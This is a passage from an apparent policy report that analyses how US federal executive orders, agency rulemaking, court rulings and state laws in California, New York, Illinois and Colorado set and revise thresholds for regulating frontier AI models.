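The law also needs less updating than a compute threshold as AI improves, because it covers a fake image if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one, whatever software produced it.

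The subject alone does not explain the success. A related bill from Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would let victims of such fakes sue the people who make or share them. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but in August Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as having passed only that chamber.

The common test gives a wide range of results for a compute threshold that only Congress could change. If nobody objected, a new number could become law in about four months, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did. If a few members objected, supporters could try to attach it to the annual defence act, which usually takes from spring or summer until December to pass. If the two parties disagreed, or if someone insisted on reopening preemption too, the threshold might not change at all.

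### The midterm elections and the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act had not reached a vote in the House by early December 2026, and Trahan was still proposing revisions to it on 19 November. If Congress does not pass it before 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to introduce it again and start over in committee.

Democrats made gains in the elections of 3 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. A new majority affects the committees fastest, because it chooses their chairs, and has less effect on the later veto points. In the example with 100 senators, replacing five of the most lenient with five of the strictest would move the senator whose vote decides an override only from 3.4 to 3.9, and the rule at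 4 would still be stuck. Trump keeps the veto until January 2029, so a safety law will need either a president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers.

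## US executive orders and agency rules

While Congress debates a safety law, the president and federal agencies make most national AI policy. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* describes an executive order as a directive from the president that requires officials in the executive branch to take or stop some action. Because the president can issue an order without a vote, it has a single veto player. This makes it quick to issue and equally quick for the next president to cancel.

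An executive order cannot create powers that the Constitution or a statute has not already given the president. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the country's steel mills by order, because no law allowed it. A president who wants to impose duties on AI companies must find an existing statute that covers the companies or ask them to cooperate, and presidents have tried both since 2023.

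### Orders on AI since 2023

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mostly gave tasks to agencies. Its main requirement for companies relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Developers had to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data, along with their safety test results. The Commerce Secretary was to consult other departments, replace these initial thresholds and update the new ones regularly.

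The industry disliked Biden's AI order, and tech groups threatened to challenge it, according to NOTUS, a news site. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, after 448 days, in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's measures. Three days later he ordered officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's AI order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

The Commerce Department had tried to give the reporting duty a firmer legal basis. On 11 September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. The public had 30 days to comment. Biden's term ended 131 days after the proposal, before the bureau had issued a final rule. A final rule would have stayed in force after the order was revoked, although the new administration could still have repealed it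 or declined to enforce it.

Trump has also replaced an order he had at first left in place. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of the federal code, lists Biden's 14 January 2025 order on AI infrastructure as revoked on 23 July 2025. The replacement was one of three AI orders Trump signed that day. According to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*, the other two promoted exports of American AI and opposed ideological bias in the tools the government uses.

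An executive order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Statutes that use the words "artificial intelligence" keep them until Congress amends the text.

### The December 2025 order against state laws

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI laws, after Republican leaders had failed to get such a block into the annual defence act. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Only the Constitution, a federal statute or treaty, or a rule made under a statute can do that.

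The executive order puts indirect pressure on states. *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2025) describes two of its methods. A Justice Department task force challenges state AI laws in court, and states with "onerous" laws may lose some federal funding. Rubin, Gass and colleagues expected legal obstacles and called the order's full effect uncertain. Pillsbury (2026) noted that by June 2026 the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

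Trump needed no one's consent to start this campaign, but its success depends on judges and on whether Congress attached conditions to the money or let the agencies do so. The order can quickly direct federal lawyers, but state laws stay in force until a court blocks them or a legislature repeals or amends them.

### The classified threshold of June 2026

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the government to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult other officials, including the president's science adviser, but does not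 need their agreement.

Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory licence, so a company that refuses faces no penalty under it.

By the common test, this is the easiest threshold in the United States to change. One official could change it within days, and because it is based on capability, it would not become outdated as training runs grow. But the public cannot see it. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the process will likely operate as a classified intelligence function rather than through public rulemaking. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

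The White House had 60 days to design the voluntary arrangement. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that it met the deadline but would not publish the result. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term, and that it excluded open models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Developers of closed models can ask officials where they stand, but outside researchers who think the threshold is too high have no published text to criticise.

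The order also faced more obstacles than the formal count suggests. The White House dropped an earlier draft, which asked for 90 days of access, about two weeks before the signing after industry complaints, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed for compulsory testing. Sacks held no veto and by then worked outside the White House. Immergut's argument that lobbies gain power from opportunities to challenge a decision applies here too. An order offers only one such opportunity, but it is very valuable to anyone the president listens to.

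Federal agencies can make binding rules using the power Congress has already given them over exports, children's data and many other subjects that involve AI. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) concluded that any regulation of the technology would have to come from Congress, which is true of a general safety law but not of rules made under this existing power.

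### How an agency makes a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the standard procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking. For an important rule it works as follows.

1. The agency identifies a statute that gives it the power to act, drafts a proposal and estimates the costs and benefits.
2. The White House reviews the draft through the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), normally for up to 90 days.
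3. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register with its reasons and evidence, and the public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days.
4. The agency answers the significant comments and revises the text. If the new version departs so far from the proposal that readers could not have foreseen it, the agency has to propose it again.
5. OIRA reviews the final version.
6. The agency publishes the final rule, which takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days later for a major rule, such as one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year.

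A rule on a compute threshold would take about seven months from published proposal to published rule, assuming a 60-day comment period, 60 days to answer the comments and a full 90-day review by OIRA. This estimate is optimistic because a disputed threshold could attract thousands of comments.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is the first veto point outside the agency. It can return a draft rule or hold it while officials from other departments argue for changes. In February 2025, Trump extended this review to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Another Trump order requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal when they propose a new one. This makes it harder to lower the threshold at which a rule applies than to raise it, because lowering it would probably count as adding a burden and raising it as removing one.

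Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can overturn a published agency rule by joint resolution, and for a limited period opponents cannot filibuster that resolution in the Senate. The president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto, so this rarely threatens a rule that the sitting president supports. The risk is greater after a change of president, because rules from the outgoing administration's last months face a new period of review. Congress had overturned 20 rules this way before 2025, and it overturned about as many in 2025 alone.

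A resolution also bars the agency from issuing a rule in "substantially the same" form unless a new statute authorizes it. If Congress struck down one update to a compute threshold, the agency could not be sure it was allowed to make another.

The courts are the last veto point, because a company affected by a rule can ask a judge to set it aside on the grounds that the agency lacked the power, skipped a step or gave poor reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court applied the same test to the repeal of a rule, finding that the Reagan administration had not adequately explained why it dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. A rule made through notice and comment is durable mainly because an agency has to go through the same procedure to repeal it.

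### Skipping the comments

The 1946 act lets an agency skip the proposal when it has "good cause", meaning advance notice would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies often use this exception to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and the public comments afterwards. In theory the agency then revises the rule in response to the comments.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies issued about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. In its sample of 123 such rules, agencies asked for comments on 77, but on 26 of those they neither answered the comments nor issued a follow-up rule.

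Courts interpret good cause narrowly, especially when an agency has created the urgency by waiting. Two COVID-19 vaccination rules from November 2021 show the limits. The workplace safety agency used an emergency power to require vaccination or testing for about 84 million workers. The agency that runs Medicare required vaccination for staff at the health facilities it pays, and cited good cause for skipping public comment. On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the workplace rule because Congress had not plainly given the agency such broad power. It let the health facility rule stand and accepted the agency's reasons for acting without delay.

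An AI agency probably could not justify an interim rule by citing the growth of training runs, because anyone can predict that growth years ahead. An unexpected jump in what models can do, such as the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos in April 2026, would be a stronger justification. The agency would still need a statute that covered the problem.

Agencies can also use the good cause exception to repeal rules. In April 2025 Trump told them to repeal regulations that they judged unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions, and to skip notice and comment where the exception allowed. If judges accept this, an agency could repeal in weeks a threshold that took a year to set.

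### The AI chip export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, and published it two days later as an interim final rule. The rule limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries but exempted 18 close partners. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

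The rule had an unusual exemption for closed models above the 10²⁶ threshold that were less advanced than the best model whose weights were already public. As open models improved, more closed models would therefore have escaped the licence requirement without any new official decision. The agency wrote this floating limit on its own, whereas the EU's legislators rejected a floating start date for the AI Act's high-risk rules.

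The comment period ended on 15 May 2025, the same day companies had to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The bureau argued that the rule would burden companies and damage relations with the dozens of countries that faced limits. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had publicly opposed the rule.

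The Trump administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule 118 days after the Biden administration published it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from the public comment procedure and most judicial review because they concern national security and foreign policy. This exemption let the Biden administration finish a complicated rule in its last week, and it let the Trump administration drop the rule just as easily. The reversal wasted the effort of any chip buyers in countries such as India or Poland who had planned around the rule.

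### The children's privacy rule

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. The FTC writes the detailed rule, which it revised in 2013. In July 2019 it asked the public whether the rule needed updating again and received more than 170,000 comments.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | The FTC asks for comments on the existing rule |
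| 11 January 2024 | The Federal Register publishes the proposed changes |
| 16 January 2025 | The five commissioners approve the final rule unanimously |
| 20 January 2025 | The new administration freezes rules that agencies have not yet published |
| 22 April 2025 | The Federal Register publishes the final rule |
| 23 June 2025 | The rule takes effect |
| 22 April 2026 | Companies must comply with most of the changes |

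The FTC took 467 days, or about 15 months, to go from published proposal to published rule, a little less than the EU's average for laws that pass at first reading. But almost four and a half years of review came before the proposal. Three people chaired the FTC during that review, one of them as acting chair, and no deadline required them to issue a proposal. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the FTC was still deciding what to propose. In its explanation of the final rule, the commission said that companies need separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to others for training AI.

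The slow procedure produced a rule that all five commissioners, from both parties, voted for, and a new administration then published and kept it. The chip rule took far less time but had no such support.

### Has rulemaking seized up?

Since the 1980s, lawyers have worried that rulemaking has become so laborious that agencies avoid it, a problem they call ossification. The best-known account is the legal scholar Thomas McGarity's 1992 article, *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. He argued that Congress, the White House and the courts had each added requirements to a once simple procedure. In response, he wrote, agencies gave ever longer explanations to keep their rules from being overturned, then turned to informal guidance instead of rules and became reluctant to reopen finished ones. If he is right, an agency may set a compute threshold once and then leave it alone,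 even if its statute allows annual updates.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee used large samples to test the argument that procedural requirements hold up rulemaking. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they studied federal rules from 1983 to 2006 and found that the requirements did not seriously reduce the number of rules or the speed at which agencies finished them. Extra procedures seemed to speed rules up at first, perhaps because agencies choose better-prepared rules for the harder route. Later on, they seemed to delay rules only slightly. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) covered the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990. After the requirements had multiplied, the department still issued many rules, and issued them fairly quickly.

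The legal scholar Richard Pierce replied in the same year that ossification is real but limited to a small number of important and disputed rules. The Interior Department issues many routine rules, such as those on hunting seasons, and these can hide long delays in other rules. Figures published by the Government Accountability Office in 2009 support him, showing that 16 rules it had followed took about four years on average and the slowest nearly 14. But 16 rules are too few to generalise from, and the office counted work done before a rule was proposed, which the Yackees' measure of speed leaves out. The children's privacy rule would look reasonably quick by their measure and very slow by the office's.

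Later research examined how often agencies revise existing rules, which matters more for a threshold. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), which McGarity wrote with Wendy Wagner, William West and Lisa Peters, found that the agencies it studied revised their rules frequently, contrary to the view that rules stay fixed once made. *Bending the Rules* (2019), by the political scientist Rachel Potter, found that officials also control the pace for political reasons, hurrying rules through while the White House, Congress and the courts are friendly and delaying them when they expect opposition.

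On this evidence, notice and comment would not prevent an agency from updating a threshold. The delay would depend on whether the agency started at all and how much developers and the White House objected. Mark and Scher (2025) are more pessimistic in *Governing AI R&D*, but they study a stricter policy that would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. They consider the limits on agency rulemaking the largest legal obstacle to that policy, because AI progress may outrun rulemaking.

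### Writing a threshold that courts will accept

Since 2022 the Supreme Court has made it riskier for agencies to stretch old statutes to cover new problems. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power-plant emissions, it relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended forty years of *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

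Suppose a statute covers "highly capable AI models that may pose severe risks" and gives an agency general power to carry it out. The agency sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and later lowers it to 10²⁵. A developer newly covered by the law could sue, arguing that its model is not "highly capable". Before 2024 the agency would have won if its reading was reasonable. Now the judge would decide which reading is best, and another judge might decide differently. If the change affected a large part of the industry, the developer could also argue that Congress never clearly authorised it.

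Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still write a statute that expressly lets an agency define a term or fill in details, or that gives it discretion through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. As Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, the Constitution also requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This requirement is not hard to meet. In 2025 the Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme even though the statute set no maximum for the fees that fund it.

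The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 paper *Legal considerations for defining "frontier model"* treats a statutory definition and an agency's more detailed one as separate tools, and discusses which elements belong in each. These could include training compute, measured capabilities, what people know about a model's risks, and how its developer releases it. The paper warns that the end of *Chevron* deference and the rise of the major questions doctrine both make it harder to update the definition quickly.

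A clause that met all these constraints might set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and direct the Commerce Secretary to raise or lower it by rule, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸, whenever that would better identify models able to cause mass casualties or major cyberattacks. The explicit power to change the threshold would address *Loper Bright*. The range would show that Congress foresaw a large expansion of the law, making a major questions challenge harder, and the stated purpose would supply the intelligible principle. Setting a date for each review would address the problem that delayed the children's privacy rule. The FRONTIER Act sets review dates and gives the official explicit power to raise the threshold, but not to lower it.

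Congress can also let agencies make some rule changes faster. A 2015 law requires agencies to adjust their fines for inflation each year and exempts these changes from notice and comment. Congress could do the same for a compute threshold that follows a published index, and the formula would leave the agency little discretion for a court to review.

### Who controls the agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

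Congress used to protect some agencies from the president by putting bipartisan commissions in charge of them, giving the members fixed terms, and letting the president remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the FTC. Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025, two months after she voted for the children's privacy rule, and she sued.

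On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter and overruled the 1935 decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority saw making rules, judging cases and suing on behalf of the United States as executive power, which the president must be able to control by dismissing those who use it. The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition".

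Tsebelis used the central bank as an example of how a country with many veto players can keep policy flexible by delegating it to an independent body. That model is now much harder to copy for AI. An AI commission would have no comparable history to rely on, so a president could dismiss members who refused to change a threshold. This would make changes faster, but it would also make them quicker to reverse after the next election.

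Congress cannot easily take back the power it gave these agencies. Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, noted that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced presidential power over regulation, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override the veto. Lawmakers gave power to bodies they expected to be independent, and the Court then created a new status quo that Congress can hardly change.

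The Congressional Research Service sees other ways for Congress to limit the president's influence, such as requiring a minimum number of members or more than a simple majority for any decision. On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, a rule requiring four votes would give the other party a veto. It would also stop the commission from acting whenever two seats were empty. The Service acknowledges that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act.

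### Speed against durability

The routes differ most in how easily a later administration can undo them. The table applies the common test to each route and, for agency rules, assumes that a statute already gives the agency power over the threshold.

| Route | Who can stop a change | Time to change the threshold | How a later administration can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified threshold under the June 2026 order | The NSA director; the president | Days | A decision by the director, or a new order |
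| Export rule | The Commerce Department; other departments; the president | Days to months, with no comment period required | A new rule, or an announcement that officials will not enforce it |
| Interim final rule | The agency; the White House; the courts | Weeks to a few months | A new rule, usually after notice and comment |
| Notice and comment | The agency; the White House; Congress together with the president; the courts | About seven months at best, often more than a year | A new rule after notice and comment, or a resolution of Congress soon after publication |

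Rules made through notice and comment are less durable than they appear in the table, because an administration that dislikes a rule can stop enforcing it, and courts seldom order an agency to take a company to court. The rule remains on the books, and a cautious company may still obey it in case the next administration resumes enforcement.

Companies also have less reason to invest in safety when they cannot rely on legal duties lasting. Biden's order lasted 448 days, and its reporting duties were in force for less time because the Commerce Secretary had up to 90 days to impose them. A notice-and-comment rule gives a developer more reason to build a permanent safety team.

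The slower route also gives people a better chance to catch mistakes. Caputo points out that people affected by a rule often know things the agency does not, and that judges who cannot assess a technical decision can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons. An agency would keep much of this benefit without the initial delay if it published an interim threshold at once and had to answer comments within six months or let the change lapse.

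Supporters of presidential control also argue that voters can hold one president responsible for a bad AI policy more easily than a commission whose members they have never heard of. That argument holds for the orders of 2023 and 2025, which anyone can read, but voters cannot judge the threshold of June 2026 because the government keeps the number secret.

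## US states that have passed and revised AI laws

California, New York, Illinois and Colorado have all passed major AI laws since 2024, and New York and Colorado have already rewritten theirs. The laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to developers of the most advanced models, as the FRONTIER Act would. Colorado's applies to AI that companies use to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire.

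### Why states finish bills that Congress does not

A state law formally needs the same agreement as a federal one. Every state has a governor who can veto bills, and every state except Nebraska has two chambers. But the people who have to agree are often closer politically. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all four states when the laws passed.

Most state bills also need only a simple majority. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a summary for members of the lower house, lists the state's AI safety bill as "Majority vote". In the earlier example, 55 of 100 senators wanted a stricter rule but needed 60 votes. In a typical state senate, 55 would be enough, and a governor who agreed would sign the bill.

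Short legislative sessions force sponsors and opponents to settle by a known date. Colorado's regular session lasts 120 days, and New York's usually ends in June. Colorado also requires committees to vote on every bill they receive, so a chair cannot simply hold one back. But a bill that fails in May usually has to wait until January.

Legislators can also copy other states' laws. Illinois took much of its law from California's and New York's, which saved drafting time, and large developers already had to prepare for similar rules elsewhere.

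The states seem to act quickly partly because there are 50 of them. If each legislature had an independent 5% chance of passing an AI safety law in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 92%, whereas Congress is a single legislature. The states also look faster because those that pass nothing get little attention.

States do not pass individual bills especially quickly. California's SB 53 took 265 days from introduction to signature, according to the dates on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Artificial intelligence models*. That is longer than the EU's omnibus took and more than twice as long as the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which hardly anyone in Congress opposed. The states' advantage is that they can pass disputed bills.

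### The bill California's governor vetoed

In August 2024 both chambers of the California Legislature passed SB 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut a model down. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and some modified versions of them (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

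The bill included a procedure for updating its definition of a covered model. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute threshold every year by regulation, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each change. If the agency did nothing, the threshold would have stayed at 10²⁶ operations.

The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, with the state Senate's consent, and could have dismissed them at will. The agency is part of the governor's administration, so a determined governor could have controlled both steps. California normally gives the public at least 45 days to comment on a proposed regulation, and a state legal office then has 30 working days to review it. By the common test, a new threshold could have become law in three to four months without a vote in the legislature.

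The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost test, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. At a price of $1 for every 10¹⁸ operations, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million. If the price halved, the same run would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, however low the agency set the compute threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous as the most expensive ones, so a law aimed at the most expensive ones could give the public false confidence (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He also wrote that any framework must keep pace with the technology. This is a fair criticism of compute and cost as measures, since the agency could not have replaced them with others. It is a weaker criticism of the bill's adaptability, because SB 1047 provided for a yearly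 update and the law Newsom signed a year later does not.

### SB 53 and its yearly advice

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that policymakers be able to update the numbers in a threshold and change what it measures.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first let the attorney general redefine by regulation which developers it covered, but amendments published on 5 September 2025 removed this power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue above which the heavier duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI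 Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. At least one change strengthened the bill. An earlier analysis by the same committee put the threshold for a catastrophic risk at 100 deaths, and the final text lowered it to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The state Senate had passed an early version 37 to 0. It accepted the final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

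SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department collected public comments until 1 June 2026. Under the criteria reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, it must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. These criteria favour definitions based on compute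 over ones based on capability.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the legislature can adopt the department's advice. The common test therefore requires a majority in both chambers and the governor's signature. If the department recommended a new threshold on 1 January 2027, and a bill to adopt it took as long as SB 53, the bill would become law in late September and normally apply from January 2028. If the largest training runs kept growing at their 2010 to 2024 pace, they would be four to five times larger by then.

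Legislators who already agree can move faster by putting the new number into a nearly finished bill, as they did with the final text of SB 53, which became law 24 days after that text was published. California requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before the last vote, so outsiders have little time to find a mistake. A law can also take effect immediately, but only if two-thirds of each chamber vote for it.

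In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, doubts that the department will be able to persuade the legislature each time. It notes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, by May 2027 a developer could match a January 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ operations using half the compute, and the law would not cover the newer model.

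In 2026 Newsom moved back towards SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. On 9 September he signed SB 813, which sets up a system for approving independent organisations that check AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Nine days later, after a series of incidents with AI agents, he ordered state officials to work on new safety rules. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of SB 1047, including the "kill switch".

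*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the resulting recommendations, which call for state safety standards, mandatory outside testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design successor systems. The formal veto points were the same as in 2024, but Newsom had changed his mind. He leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor will decide whether to sign any bill that follows.

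### New York's chapter amendments

New York's legislature passes most of its bills by June, but it can send them to the governor at any time until the end of the year. The governor uses these months to ask for changes. If the two sides agree, the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce a second one with the changes. New Yorkers call these changes chapter amendments because each new law becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws.

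New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, she reportedly threatened to veto it unless legislators replaced the whole text with California's law. Legislative leaders won back some of their provisions, and she signed the bill on 19 December.

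Legislators introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it 80 days later, on 27 March. That is a very short time to revise a law, but the bargaining had taken place in the six months before the bill's introduction.

According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the original bill used spending on compute to decide which developers it covered, and the amendments replaced this test with yearly revenue above $500 million. The amendments also lowered the penalties and created an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

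Revenue is easy to check, but a new company that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing would escape the main duties, even if its models were among the most capable.

The Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, including rules that spell out what developers must do, subject to New York's usual 60-day comment period. Changing a number in the statute would normally take another law, and a developer could sue if the department tried to do it by regulation.

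Chapter amendments let a governor do more than accept or reject a bill. Hochul could propose her own text and threaten a veto if legislators refused it, which made her the agenda setter at the last stage. The public had followed months of debate on a bill that never took effect in that form, while leaders negotiated its replacement in private. Both chambers still had to pass the amendments, but their leaders had already promised the result.

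### Illinois and the audits California dropped

The Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 27 May 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Like California's law, the act sets thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for all frontier developers and $500 million in revenue for large ones.

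Illinois added a requirement, which California had removed ten months earlier, that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the whistleblower protections and a duty to file disclosures with the state begin on 1 January 2027, and the audits and published safety plans begin a year later. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but also gives opponents a full legislative session to seek changes. Illinois had not revised the law by early December 2026, and changing its thresholds would normally require a new law.

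### Colorado's law that never took effect

Colorado's original AI Act required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies using these systems also had to assess the systems' effects every year. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in 2024 but asked the legislature to revisit it before it took effect (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

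| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Polis signs the AI Act, due to start on 1 February 2026 |
| May 2025 | The regular session ends without agreement on changes |
| August 2025 | A special session moves the start to 30 June 2026 |
| October 2025 | Polis sets up a working group |
| Mid-March 2026 | The working group publishes a proposal |
| April 2026 | A federal court suspends enforcement of the 2024 act |
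| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs SB 26-189, which replaces the act |
| 1 January 2027 | The replacement is due to take effect |

Although Democrats controlled every institution, they needed two years to agree on the substance. This fits Tsebelis's view that the distance between veto players matters as well as their number. One side wanted strong consumer protection, and the other feared that companies would avoid Colorado. The special session, which Polis had called mainly to address the state budget, postponed the law within a week of opening. As in Brussels, negotiators found it much easier to agree on a later date than on what to require of companies.

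Colorado legislators repeatedly faced the law's start date as a deadline. They postponed it in 2025 and reached an agreement in 2026. The working group included legislators and the offices of the governor and the attorney general, so those whose agreement mattered negotiated before there was a bill. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the legislature adopted the group's proposal almost word for word about two months after its publication. The lawsuit by xAI and the Justice Department probably added pressure.

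The replacement drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. It still requires informing people and keeping records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The attorney general must still write rules to carry out the law. Soon after the signing, LawFuel reported that a court stay was holding up this work, so the new date could also be pushed back.

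### Comparing the revisions

| State | Revision time | Who can change what the law covers | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 not yet revised; it took 265 days to pass | The legislature and governor, after yearly official advice | Softened before passage; new laws and proposals since September 2026 would tighten it |
| New York | 80 days, after six months of bargaining | The legislature and governor; a state department makes detailed rules | Softened |
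| Illinois | Not yet revised | The legislature and governor | Stricter than the laws it copied |
| Colorado | About a week for the first delay; at most two months for the replacement | The legislature and governor; the attorney general makes detailed rules | Delayed, then softened and delayed again |

Every finished revision of an existing law in these states has delayed or softened it. One reason is that New York and Colorado both made their changes before the law applied, when companies could already estimate what the duties would cost but nobody could yet point to harm that the law had failed to prevent. States have so far tightened their rules by passing new laws, such as the Illinois audit rule, after the incidents of 2026. A state may find it easier to tighten a law already in force once incident reports produced under it show where it falls short.

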